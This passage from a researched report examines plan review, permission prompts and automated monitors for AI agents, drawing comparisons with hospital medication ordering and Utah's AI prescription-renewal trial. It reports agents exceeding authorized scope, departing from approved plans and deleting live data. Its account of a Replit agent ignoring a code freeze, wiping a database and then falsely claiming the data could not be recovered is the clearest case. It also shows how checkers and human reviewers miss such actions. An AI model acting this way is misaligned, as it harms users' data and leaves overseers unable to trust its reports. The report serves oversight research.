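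The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the accuracy figures do not apply to them. People would probably still review plans in the same way. They tended to accept a plan that looked orderly, and some of them made good plans worse. If stronger models write fewer bad plans, reviewers will have fewer errors to fix and more good plans that they could make worse.

The study measured correct results, not harm. A payment to the wrong account and a failure to pay would both count as incorrect, though the misdirected payment is much worse for the user.

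### Can people stop a harmful action when they see it?

Plans may help even when people are poor at catching errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways for 48 people to supervise an agent on live websites. The agent attempted fewer problematic actions under the strategies that involved a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. The plan may have helped by guiding the agent rather than by improving users' review. With so few participants and strategies, this is suggestive at best.

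In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested more directly whether people stop unauthorized actions. The study had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them without authorization, such as reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

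One group approved or refused every action. In another, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. The last group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they chose whether the assistant could always act, could never act, or had to ask first.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
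|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Every group had a check. Without one, all seven unauthorized actions would have gone ahead because they were in the script, so even the weakest arrangement stopped two in five. The two groups without advance rules also let through 94% and 97% of the necessary actions, and the rate stayed high in the third group, so people weren't blocking at random.

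The screening model sent all seven unauthorized actions to the user every time, but people approved 46% of them, and those actions took effect. A test that measured only the model's verdicts would have missed these approvals.

Rules set in advance did worst because people seldom made a firm decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most actions came back to them for approval, and they then approved two-thirds of the unauthorized ones. That rate may be high partly because people who firmly opposed access to private data could choose "never" and would not see a request to read messages. Those who did see one were probably more willing to agree.

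The comparison with this group is weaker than the other one because Yan added participants to it after random assignment had ended. Some of the unauthorized actions were also arguably helpful. In each group, at least 84% of the people who received the request let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Users don't always mind actions they didn't request, so these figures measure unauthorized actions better than they measure harm.

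### Checking a plan against fixed rules

An automatic check doesn't get tired or approve an action because it looks useful, but designers have to choose when it runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off. Checking a full plan can stop it before anything irreversible happens, but it requires a complete plan. Designers can check each action even when the plan keeps changing, though this can't cover steps the agent hasn't chosen yet.

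Soteria checks both the plan and each action. The planner writes a flowchart with conditions, and software tries to prove that no route through it breaks a rule. One airline rule, for example, forbids cancelling a reservation until the agent has confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. If a plan skips that step, the software reports the fault and the planner tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes, the agent uses the best one it has. A separate monitor then compares each proposed action with the same rules and blocks any violation.

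The researchers added these parts one at a time and tested the agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks. In the first row below, which comes from their main comparison, the agent received the airline's policy as text but wrote no formal plan.

| Arrangement | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks completed without a violation, GPT-5.4-mini | Same, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
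| No plan | 29 | 25 | 34% | 28% |
| Plan without a check | 13 | 27 | 44% | 32% |
| Plan check added | 10 | 24 | 46% | 32% |
| Ready-made procedures added | 12 | 22 | 50% | 38% |
| Check of each action added | 0 | 0 | 60% | 62% |

Having the agent write a plan more than halved the violations with one model and made almost no difference with the other. Adding a check of the plan reduced violations by only three with each model. These reductions could be due to chance, since the agent attempted each task only once.

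The likely reason is that the plan was advisory. The agent could see which steps remained but could choose a different action. In a related test with the ready-made procedures, 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed the check, but the agent broke rules 12 times. Most of those violations were therefore probably execution errors, like a nurse picking up the wrong vial after the pharmacist has approved the right order.

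Checking each action removed every remaining violation, but a working monitor was almost certain to do so because it blocked violations of the same rules that the researchers used to count them. The count would not include an action that harmed a customer without breaking a written rule. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while going through the results. Writing and checking the rules took them a few hours for each of three sets of tasks.

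Blocking actions didn't prevent the agent from finishing its work, because it could find another way forward in the plan. Gemini completed 62% of the airline tasks both with and without the monitor, but without it, more than a third of those completions involved a violation. A plan can also enforce requirements that blocking cannot, such as rereading a file after changing it, because the agent violates them by omitting a step.

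With Claude Opus 4.6, the full system raised completion of the airline tasks from 64% to 88% but lowered completion of a set of file and document tasks from 30% to 19%. The share of file and document tasks completed without a violation still rose, from 12% to 19%. The airline tasks cost about two and a half times as much to run, because the planner wrote a new plan after each message from the customer.

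### Valid plans can still be wrong

A rule can test whether an action is possible or permitted without showing whether the user wants it. *SAGE* (2026) describes a rule-based check for robot plans. On 38 tasks with four models, the check blocked 206 actions that could not have worked, such as putting an object into a closed container. On a separate benchmark, the plans became more valid but no more likely to achieve the right goal.

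Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found the same limit in software that checks an agent's computer commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10% of valid ones. The test set contained four invalid commands for every valid one, which is unlikely in normal use. If only 50 of every 1,000 commands were invalid, the software would catch about 48 of them but also flag 95 valid ones. About two in three alarms would then be false, and hospital staff often ignore alarms that are usually false.

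Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when an error is certain. Checking only a command's syntax and whether the program exists caught half of the errors with no false alarms. The software could show warnings for other possible errors.

The way an agent writes down an action also affects whether a check can catch a mistake. Suppose an agent plans to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file. If someone adds a line near the top before the edit takes place, the edit overwrites the wrong lines. In Althoubi's tests, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message after a shift of one line. When the edit instead quoted the exact text to replace, the software either found that text or rejected the edit. The harmful changes in these tests took effect, but the researcher constructed the edits, and no agent was working on a real task.

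None of these rules would stop the sales figures from going to the company-wide mailing list, because that action is valid too.

### Asking a second model

A language model can consider the user's request as well as the rules, which should help with errors nobody foresaw. Verma and colleagues tested this in 400 scenarios, including financial transactions, health records and system administration, with four models as the agent. They work for the organization that makes the checker.

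| Check | Unsafe tool calls | Tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 70.2% | – |
| Of the agent's written reply only | 8.1% | 71.0% | 2.0% |
| Of each tool call | 7.7% | 70.8% | 2.2% |
| Of each tool call, with a chance to revise the plan | 7.1% | 71.3% | 1.7% |

Checking each tool call cut unsafe calls by about a quarter, and this was probably not chance (P = 0.027). Letting the agent revise its plan after an objection brought the total reduction to a third, but the extra gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between checking the tool call and reading the agent's reply was also too small to distinguish from chance. One of the paper's charts shows much lower completion rates (34% to 38%), but the check made little difference there too.

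The average combines kinds of work with very different results. With plan revision, unsafe calls fell from 21.5% to 10.5% in file and database tasks, but only from 21.5% to 16.5% in system administration. As in OSGuard, adding the check seems to involve little overhead or risk, but most of the harmful actions still got past it.

Making a checker stricter can also make it refuse more harmless tasks. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a checking model that reasoned at length before deciding refused slightly more harmful tasks than one that answered directly, but it also refused substantially more harmless ones.

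Plans may be especially likely to set off false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares checks for robots at two points. A checker called Llama Guard flagged 18% of safe tasks when applied to the robot's plan, but only 3% at the earlier perception stage. With another checker, EMBGuard, the rates were 27% and 18%. The suggested explanation is that a detailed plan contains action words that look dangerous out of context. For instance, a step to pick up the knife may look dangerous even when the task is to make a salad.

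Those false alarms meant the robot completed fewer safe tasks. It completed 62% of them with no checker and 45% when EMBGuard examined its plans. Giving the checker an image from the robot's camera raised that to 51%, though it may not have judged the plans any better. According to the paper, the image dilutes the signs of danger, so the checker blocks fewer harmless instructions but also lets attacks through.

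### Advice without a check

Some of the benefit of a plan stage might not require any checking. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) draws 15 rules from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. One rule is to fix the program when a test fails rather than weaken the test. The agent reads the relevant rules before it acts, but no software enforces them.

Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 tasks, running each task three times with the rules and three times without. Every task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share completed successfully rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. Dai and Wang name unnecessary refusals as the main drawback.

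This is a larger drop than either OSGuard or RAIL Guard achieved with a second model, but the results aren't directly comparable. "Abnormal" covers behavior such as inventing a result, which may not harm anyone. The rules also came from failures on the same kind of task, with the same kinds of trap, so they may work less well elsewhere. Written advice isn't always enough. In the Soteria experiment, the agents without a check were given the airline's policy and still broke it dozens of times.

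## What new errors does a plan stage bring to agents?

When a plan is only advisory, an agent can get it approved and then do something else, as agents in the Soteria experiment apparently did. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents depart from their plans.

### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

The study used three models and four benchmarks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). The model wrote a plan, and an ordinary ReAct executor running on the same model received it as text. A program then compared the plan with the agent's actions. A run counted as following its plan if the agent carried out every step the program could check, in the order the plan gave.

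| Runs that kept the plan | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

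Each range runs from the lowest of the three models to the highest. On WebArena, for example, DeepSeek-V4 kept 85% of its shortest plans but only 25% of those with more than ten steps.

Part of that drop is expected, because missing a single step breaks the whole plan and longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent that followed each step 95% of the time would follow 86% of three-step plans and 57% of eleven-step plans. DeepSeek-V4's drop was steeper, perhaps because harder tasks tend to have longer plans, but its figure for the longest plans varied widely between repeated runs.

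The program allowed extra actions between the planned steps. An agent that completed its plan but also deleted a folder would count as having kept the plan, so these figures don't measure unplanned harmful actions. They also count harmless departures as failures to keep the plan, such as skipping a step that turned out to be unnecessary. Even people find it hard to judge whether an agent kept its plan. Two annotators who read 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed only weakly with each other (a kappa of 0.35), and the program agreed with them about as weakly. The exact percentages are therefore rough, but every model on every benchmark kept its longest plans less often than its shortest.

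Oota and colleagues also built four executors that enforce a plan. One follows a complete plan without revising it, and the others revise the plan, divide it into subtasks, or try several plans. The choice of executor made a large difference to DeepSeek-V4's results.

| Tasks completed | No plan | Plan given as text | Fixed plan, enforced | Best enforced design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 56% | 92% |
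| Mind2Web | 6% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 36% | 37% | 44% |
| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 37% | 58% |

Holding the agent to one fixed plan helped a little on ALFWorld and hurt on WebArena. The design that reached 92% carries out several plans separately and keeps the best result. Extra attempts explain only part of its advantage, since it also beat three attempts by an agent with no plan. But the method works only where the agent can start again, which rules out tasks with actions it can't undo, such as emailing sales figures.

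The researchers also picked the best design after seeing the results. When DeepSeek-V4 chose a design for each task itself, it completed 72% of ALFWorld tasks and 46% of WebArena tasks. The WebArena result was about the same as when the plan was given as text.

A model scored the quality of the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, but the scores barely correlated with the agent's success (0.18 at most). DeepSeek-V4's advisory plans averaged 2.84, yet fewer than half of those runs succeeded. A plan check based on such scores would have approved most of the failures.

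### An instruction that nothing enforced

A user's instruction can be advisory too. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

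Most of the details come from the customer, SaaStr, which says the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, including in eleven warnings in capital letters. Jason Lemkin, who was running the project, posted screenshots that mention a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). That directive required a plan stage, but no software made the agent wait for approval. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr hadn't realized that its test and live versions shared one database.

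The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. That was false. As The Stack points out, Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, and SaaStr got its data back. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but that account of the cause is no more reliable than its claim about recovery.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and restricting the agent to the test side by default. Its documentation now describes the two as separate environments. This separation would have protected SaaStr's data even from an agent that ignored every instruction. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

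### Errors that remain when the agent follows its plan

An agent that follows its plan can still cause harm if the plan is wrong or if someone approves it for a bad reason. Some of these errors also occur in agents with no plan stage, but an approved plan can make it look as if someone has already ruled them out.

| Error | Hospital counterpart | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible plan for a misread request | Clear, complete order for the wrong treatment | Measured, but without a plan stage |
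| Right step aimed at the wrong target | Order in the wrong patient's record | Measured, including with a recorded and checked intention |
| Plan gone stale | Dose based on an old weight | Shown in constructed tests, with no everyday rate |
| Wording that hides a detail of the action | 160 mg entered as 160 mg per kilogram | Omissions measured; effect on reviewers inferred from hospitals |
| Checker that shares the planner's blind spot | Pharmacist who recalculates a dose from the same wrong weight | Measured for single actions; inferred for whole plans |
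| Approval by habit | Routine alert overrides | Measured for single commands; inferred for plans |
| One approval stretched to cover later actions | Old order still active after a dose change | A few documented cases |

### Misread requests and wrong targets

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A plan to "delete old branches" would have repeated the request almost word for word, so the user would probably have approved it.

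In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user asking an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, but another, with "old" in its name, is the only backup of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted it. The researchers also compared pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code exceeded its permission in 17.1% of runs without this statement and in none with it.

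Vague requests cause even more trouble in system administration. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 requests written for 69 kinds of task. In 56% to 68% of the runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Vagueness about the target was the biggest cause of agents acting on the wrong one. Agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake could do widespread damage. Many of the requests were vague on purpose, so everyday error rates are probably lower.

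Neither study included a plan check, so they measured how often an agent misreads a request but not how many of those misreadings a reviewer would catch.

Sometimes the agent understands the action but chooses the wrong object. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. An agent reportedly working on a test version of the system deleted the live database and its backups.

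An agent is most likely to propose an action outside its permitted scope when it has to work out the target for itself. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on four kinds of maintenance task. When the request named the target, the agents proposed an out-of-scope action for at most 3% of requests. When the request gave only a range of ticket numbers and didn't say that the items had to be the user's own, two of the agents each did so for 31% of requests and the third for 75%.

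Recording the agent's intention doesn't solve this. In *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the planner had to state a goal and quote the user before each step. Even after the researchers clarified the terms in the requests, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything still changed a wrong target.

### Plans that go out of date

When an agent chooses each action just before taking it, there is little time for its information to become outdated. Writing a plan first creates a delay, and waiting for approval lengthens it. If the finance team replaces its mailing list while the plan is in the manager's inbox, the approved address will be wrong.

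*STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change partway through a task, lists sticking to an outdated plan among the dominant failures. After a change, models often repeated nearly the same tool calls without looking at the new situation. In one case, the agent kept trying a route that had become blocked.

Giving the agent newer information doesn't necessarily help, because the plan may still be based on the old information. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) tested this by having one agent pass a plan to another after the data had changed. The software that checked these handoffs caught none of 30 conflicts. When the plan listed which version of the data it relied on, the same software caught all 30.

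Not every change makes a plan unsafe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to release a set of data because the data has passed validation. An auditor might then update the record without affecting the release, or a later validation might fail. A check for any change to the record would stop the agent in both cases. A check of whether the data is still eligible would stop it only in the second, but someone has to specify in advance which facts determine eligibility.

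These tests show how a plan goes stale and how software can detect it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. That must depend on how long plans wait before execution and how many other people are changing the same files.

### Details that the reviewer can't see

A plan in ordinary language can accurately describe a step's purpose but leave out what makes it dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a user asked for read-only access to billing information, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check of the action blocked it. A plan step that said "set up billing access" would have described the read-only role and the administrative role equally well.

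Wang and colleagues found that such omissions are common. When the planner wrote its own commands, the objects it was about to change appeared in the command but rarely in its stated goal. Reviewers probably miss errors for this reason, as the staff in San Francisco missed the unit beside a dose they expected to see, but the study didn't test this.

Even an exact command can leave out facts needed to judge it, such as who owns a job that the command cancels by number. Yang and colleagues gave several models explicit rules about which jobs the agent could cancel. The models still approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they saw only the request and the commands. They approved 4% when they also saw the results of the agent's earlier searches, which listed each job's owner.

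### A checker with the same blind spot

The same study gives the best measurement of a checker that lacks the same information the planner lacked. All three coding agents can use a second model, a permission checker, to approve or block actions in the user's place. The researchers compared the checker's decisions with an answer key that defined which objects the agent was allowed to change.

The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked permitted actions, at rates too similar to those for out-of-scope actions to show that they could distinguish the two.

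Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the user might have asked the agent to delete old files without saying to leave colleagues' files alone. The planner guessed what the user wanted, and the checker had no better basis for judging the guess. Neither a stronger checking model nor more information about the files reliably helped.

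The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The checkers approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents started over with the rules included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Stating the limits helped far more than using a stronger checker, although the rules came from the answer key and so were complete and correct, which few users' instructions will be.

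In one run, even with the added rules, the Codex checker approved 16 of the 30 actions it rated as poorly authorized but only moderately risky. The reason in most of its explanations was that the effects would be small or reversible.

These checkers judged single actions, not whole plans. A plan checker that sees only the request and the plan would presumably have the same weakness, because neither would contain the missing rule.

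### How often do people approve without reading?

Anthropic reported in one article that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in a later one that they accepted 97% by August 2026. As with alert overrides, a high acceptance rate alone can't show that people have stopped reading the requests, since most commands are safe.

Anthropic ran a more informative test, using planted errors. It had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published these results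 to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, but a refusal rate this low would be worrying even if careful users did several times better.

The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. In Yang and colleagues' test, however, the Claude Code checker blocked only 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions, probably because deleting a colleague's file looks like any other deletion, whereas a plainly destructive command looks dangerous by itself.

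Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic usage study, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom.

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented and 3% of the requests. This is encouraging, but the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because a programmer may reject a safe plan to ask for a different approach. In the experiment with six everyday tasks, most people trusted plans that contained errors.

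People could also start approving plans out of habit if agents ask dozens of times a day, as happened with hospital alerts. This is only an inference so far, because the planted test covered single commands.

### One approval, many actions

A check can also treat permission for one action as permission for another. Anthropic tested an early version of its automatic check on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the check took this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Nine misses are too few to show how common this error is.

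People also extend their approvals to later cases by turning them into standing rules. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without further approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. In a test Yan cites, an assistant turned simulated users' individual decisions into broader rules. A rule that suited the first case sometimes didn't fit a later one.

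A plan is especially easy to stretch beyond what was approved because one approval covers many actions. Suppose the manager approves a plan to send the March figures to the finance team, and someone on the team replies asking for the payroll file as well. The agent might treat the request as part of the approved task, and a checker that sees the manager's approval might do the same.

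## What happens when an AI system writes or checks the medication order?

Since January 2026, an AI system in Utah has been writing prescription renewals for real patients as part of a trial. In the first phase, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, much as a person might check an agent's plan. Other AI systems copy or check orders that doctors wrote. An AI that writes orders can introduce new errors, while the main risk with one that checks orders is that it misses errors.

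### How the Utah renewals work

Doctronic, a company whose AI answers health questions online, runs the trial under a contract with the state. Utah law allows officials to waive some rules temporarily so companies can test AI products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

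The original list had 192 entries, including vitamins, antidepressants, birth control, diabetes drugs and the blood thinner rivaroxaban. Lamotrigine, the seizure drug that is dangerous to restart at full dose, wasn't on it.

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and compares them with records from Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician. Otherwise, the AI asks why the patient takes the drug and how well it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It then recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a physician. Pharmacists can see that an AI wrote the renewal and can also refer it to a physician.

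Under the contract, the physicians' review shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Only the first phase lets a physician catch an error before the order goes out. A later review can still limit the harm from a drug that causes problems slowly, because the patient will have taken only a few doses of a 90-day supply. But it may come too late for someone who renews a blood thinner after starting to bleed.

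The contract lists the measures for judging each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set the level required to pass. Accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample of renewals in that phase, not every one. The trial was still in phase one after seven months.

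### What physicians' agreement can show

The state released results from the first five months. The percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* work out roughly as follows for every 100 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
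| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 19 |
| Refer to a physician | Thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure favors the AI because the second opinion could only raise it. The second physicians apparently disagreed with about two-thirds of the requests for more information, so they might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first physicians approved, but nobody reported asking them to review those. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides offer a fairer comparison, reporting that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

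Even that comparison has a serious limitation, because the physicians judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered and could easily miss the same things. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a patient's full health record might add, such as recent blood tests and blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a hospital note that someone had stopped the drug. Without that information, the AI could accurately renew a prescription that no longer suits the patient, and a physician looking at the same answers might approve it. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a related objection, that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the AI can't.

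Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and they may also have deferred to the AI's recommendation. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use without review. That seems right, although a low rate would have been a good reason to stop.

The safety record so far covers a period when a physician had to authorize every prescription, so it provides little evidence about how safe the AI is working alone. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When physicians and the AI disagreed, the company rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst.

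### Who should decide that the AI is ready?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticized the trial in April 2026 on legal and practical grounds. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he argues that the software meets the federal definition of a medical device, which would mean the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

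Bressman objects that companies are setting their own benchmarks, persuading a regulator to accept them, and studying performance only after deployment. Bressman would instead license AI systems somewhat as states license doctors, with national standards, tests of competence before practice, and continued monitoring. A written exam wouldn't be enough, because a model can pass one and still invent facts or agree too readily with a patient.

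The contract supports part of this criticism, since its safety protocol is Doctronic's own proposal. But state officials had outside clinicians review the drug list and removed several drugs before launch.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected, three days after Bressman's article. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and it asked the state to suspend the trial. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. Officials refused the next day, pointing out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and that the state could cancel the trial at any time. This is a good defense of phase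 one, but it doesn't answer the board's worry about what happens when the advance review ends.

The company bases its case on the harm patients suffer when they run out of medicine. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. State officials cite the same number of deaths but describe them only as associated with missed medication. The trial hasn't yet shown that its patients miss fewer doses.

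In May, the state considered making Doctronic obtain each patient's health record or provide a free video visit. It instead recommended a weaker rule that would require the company to offer both but let the patient decline. Officials reasoned that a strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. They also noted that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on pharmacy records alone. But they conceded that pharmacists can talk to the patient face to face, and that a full record matters most for long-term illness.

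The same memo casts doubt on how cautious the drug list was. Officials wrote that the list excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, but they also proposed requiring blood tests for patients renewing clopidogrel (an anti-clotting drug), chlorthalidone (a diuretic) or either of two blood thinners. They recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The state's slides confirm that one drug was removed but don't name it.

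Officials also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which ruled out liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. They wanted both provisions removed for renewals. If the company doesn't pay for the injuries its system causes, it has less reason to keep paying physicians to look for errors.

Utah has since gone beyond renewals, approving three more trials in October 2026 that cover acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). In the acne trial, an AI from Nolla Health writes a patient's first prescription, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue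 initial prescriptions*, 2026). This is a larger step than renewing a prescription because the AI chooses the treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor chose.

### Drafting orders in a hospital

A hospital patient may need a dozen new drug and test orders in a day. CAREAgent, a research system from Shanghai, tries to write all of them. Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026) designed it to assess the patient's condition, settle on a diagnosis, write the orders and rank them by urgency, looking up clinical information as it works. Each drug order includes a name, dose, route, frequency, duration and reason, so it has every field a hospital's order form would require.

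Hou and colleagues compared the system's orders with reference orders for the same patients. Precision is the share of the system's orders that match a reference order, and recall is the share of reference orders that the system produced.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MedChain | 27% | 52% |
| Emergency patients at one hospital | 23% | 40% |
| ClinicalBench (not used in training) | 33% | 40% |

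CAREAgent scored 24% to 32% on the combined measure, F1, and beat seven other systems on all three sets. On ClinicalBench, it beat the next-best system by less than one percentage point.

These scores measure how closely orders match the reference orders, not how safe they are. Two doctors might reasonably choose different drugs, so an order that doesn't match may be fine. The scores also give no extra weight to dangerous errors, so an unnecessary heart tracing can lower a score as much as a harmful drug.

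Still, judging by the scores, a doctor would probably have a lot of work to do on such a draft. Roughly three-quarters of the proposed orders would differ from the reference, and about half or more of the reference orders would be missing. Missing orders are probably harder to catch because they aren't on the screen for the doctor to question. An order was missing in this way for the patient who died after doctors treated low potassium but not low magnesium.

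Most medical agents leave the final decision to a person. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, write that current systems gather information and do preparatory work, while a clinician approves anything important. In the first phase in Utah, for example, the AI drafts the renewal and a physician accepts it or asks for more. Similarly, a system called daGOAT used laboratory data to prescribe an immune-suppressing drug after a transplant, unless a physician vetoed it. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, know of no other published trial that followed patients as an AI prescribed for them.

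### Fewer near misses at Amazon's pharmacy

A pharmacy can also introduce an error when it turns a correct prescription into directions for the patient. Changing one word, from "weekly" to "daily", can cause a dangerous overdose. *An AI “Copilot” Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk* (Waikar, 2025) describes MEDIC, a language model that writes these directions for Amazon Pharmacy. Mohsen Bayati of Stanford worked on it with Amazon researchers.

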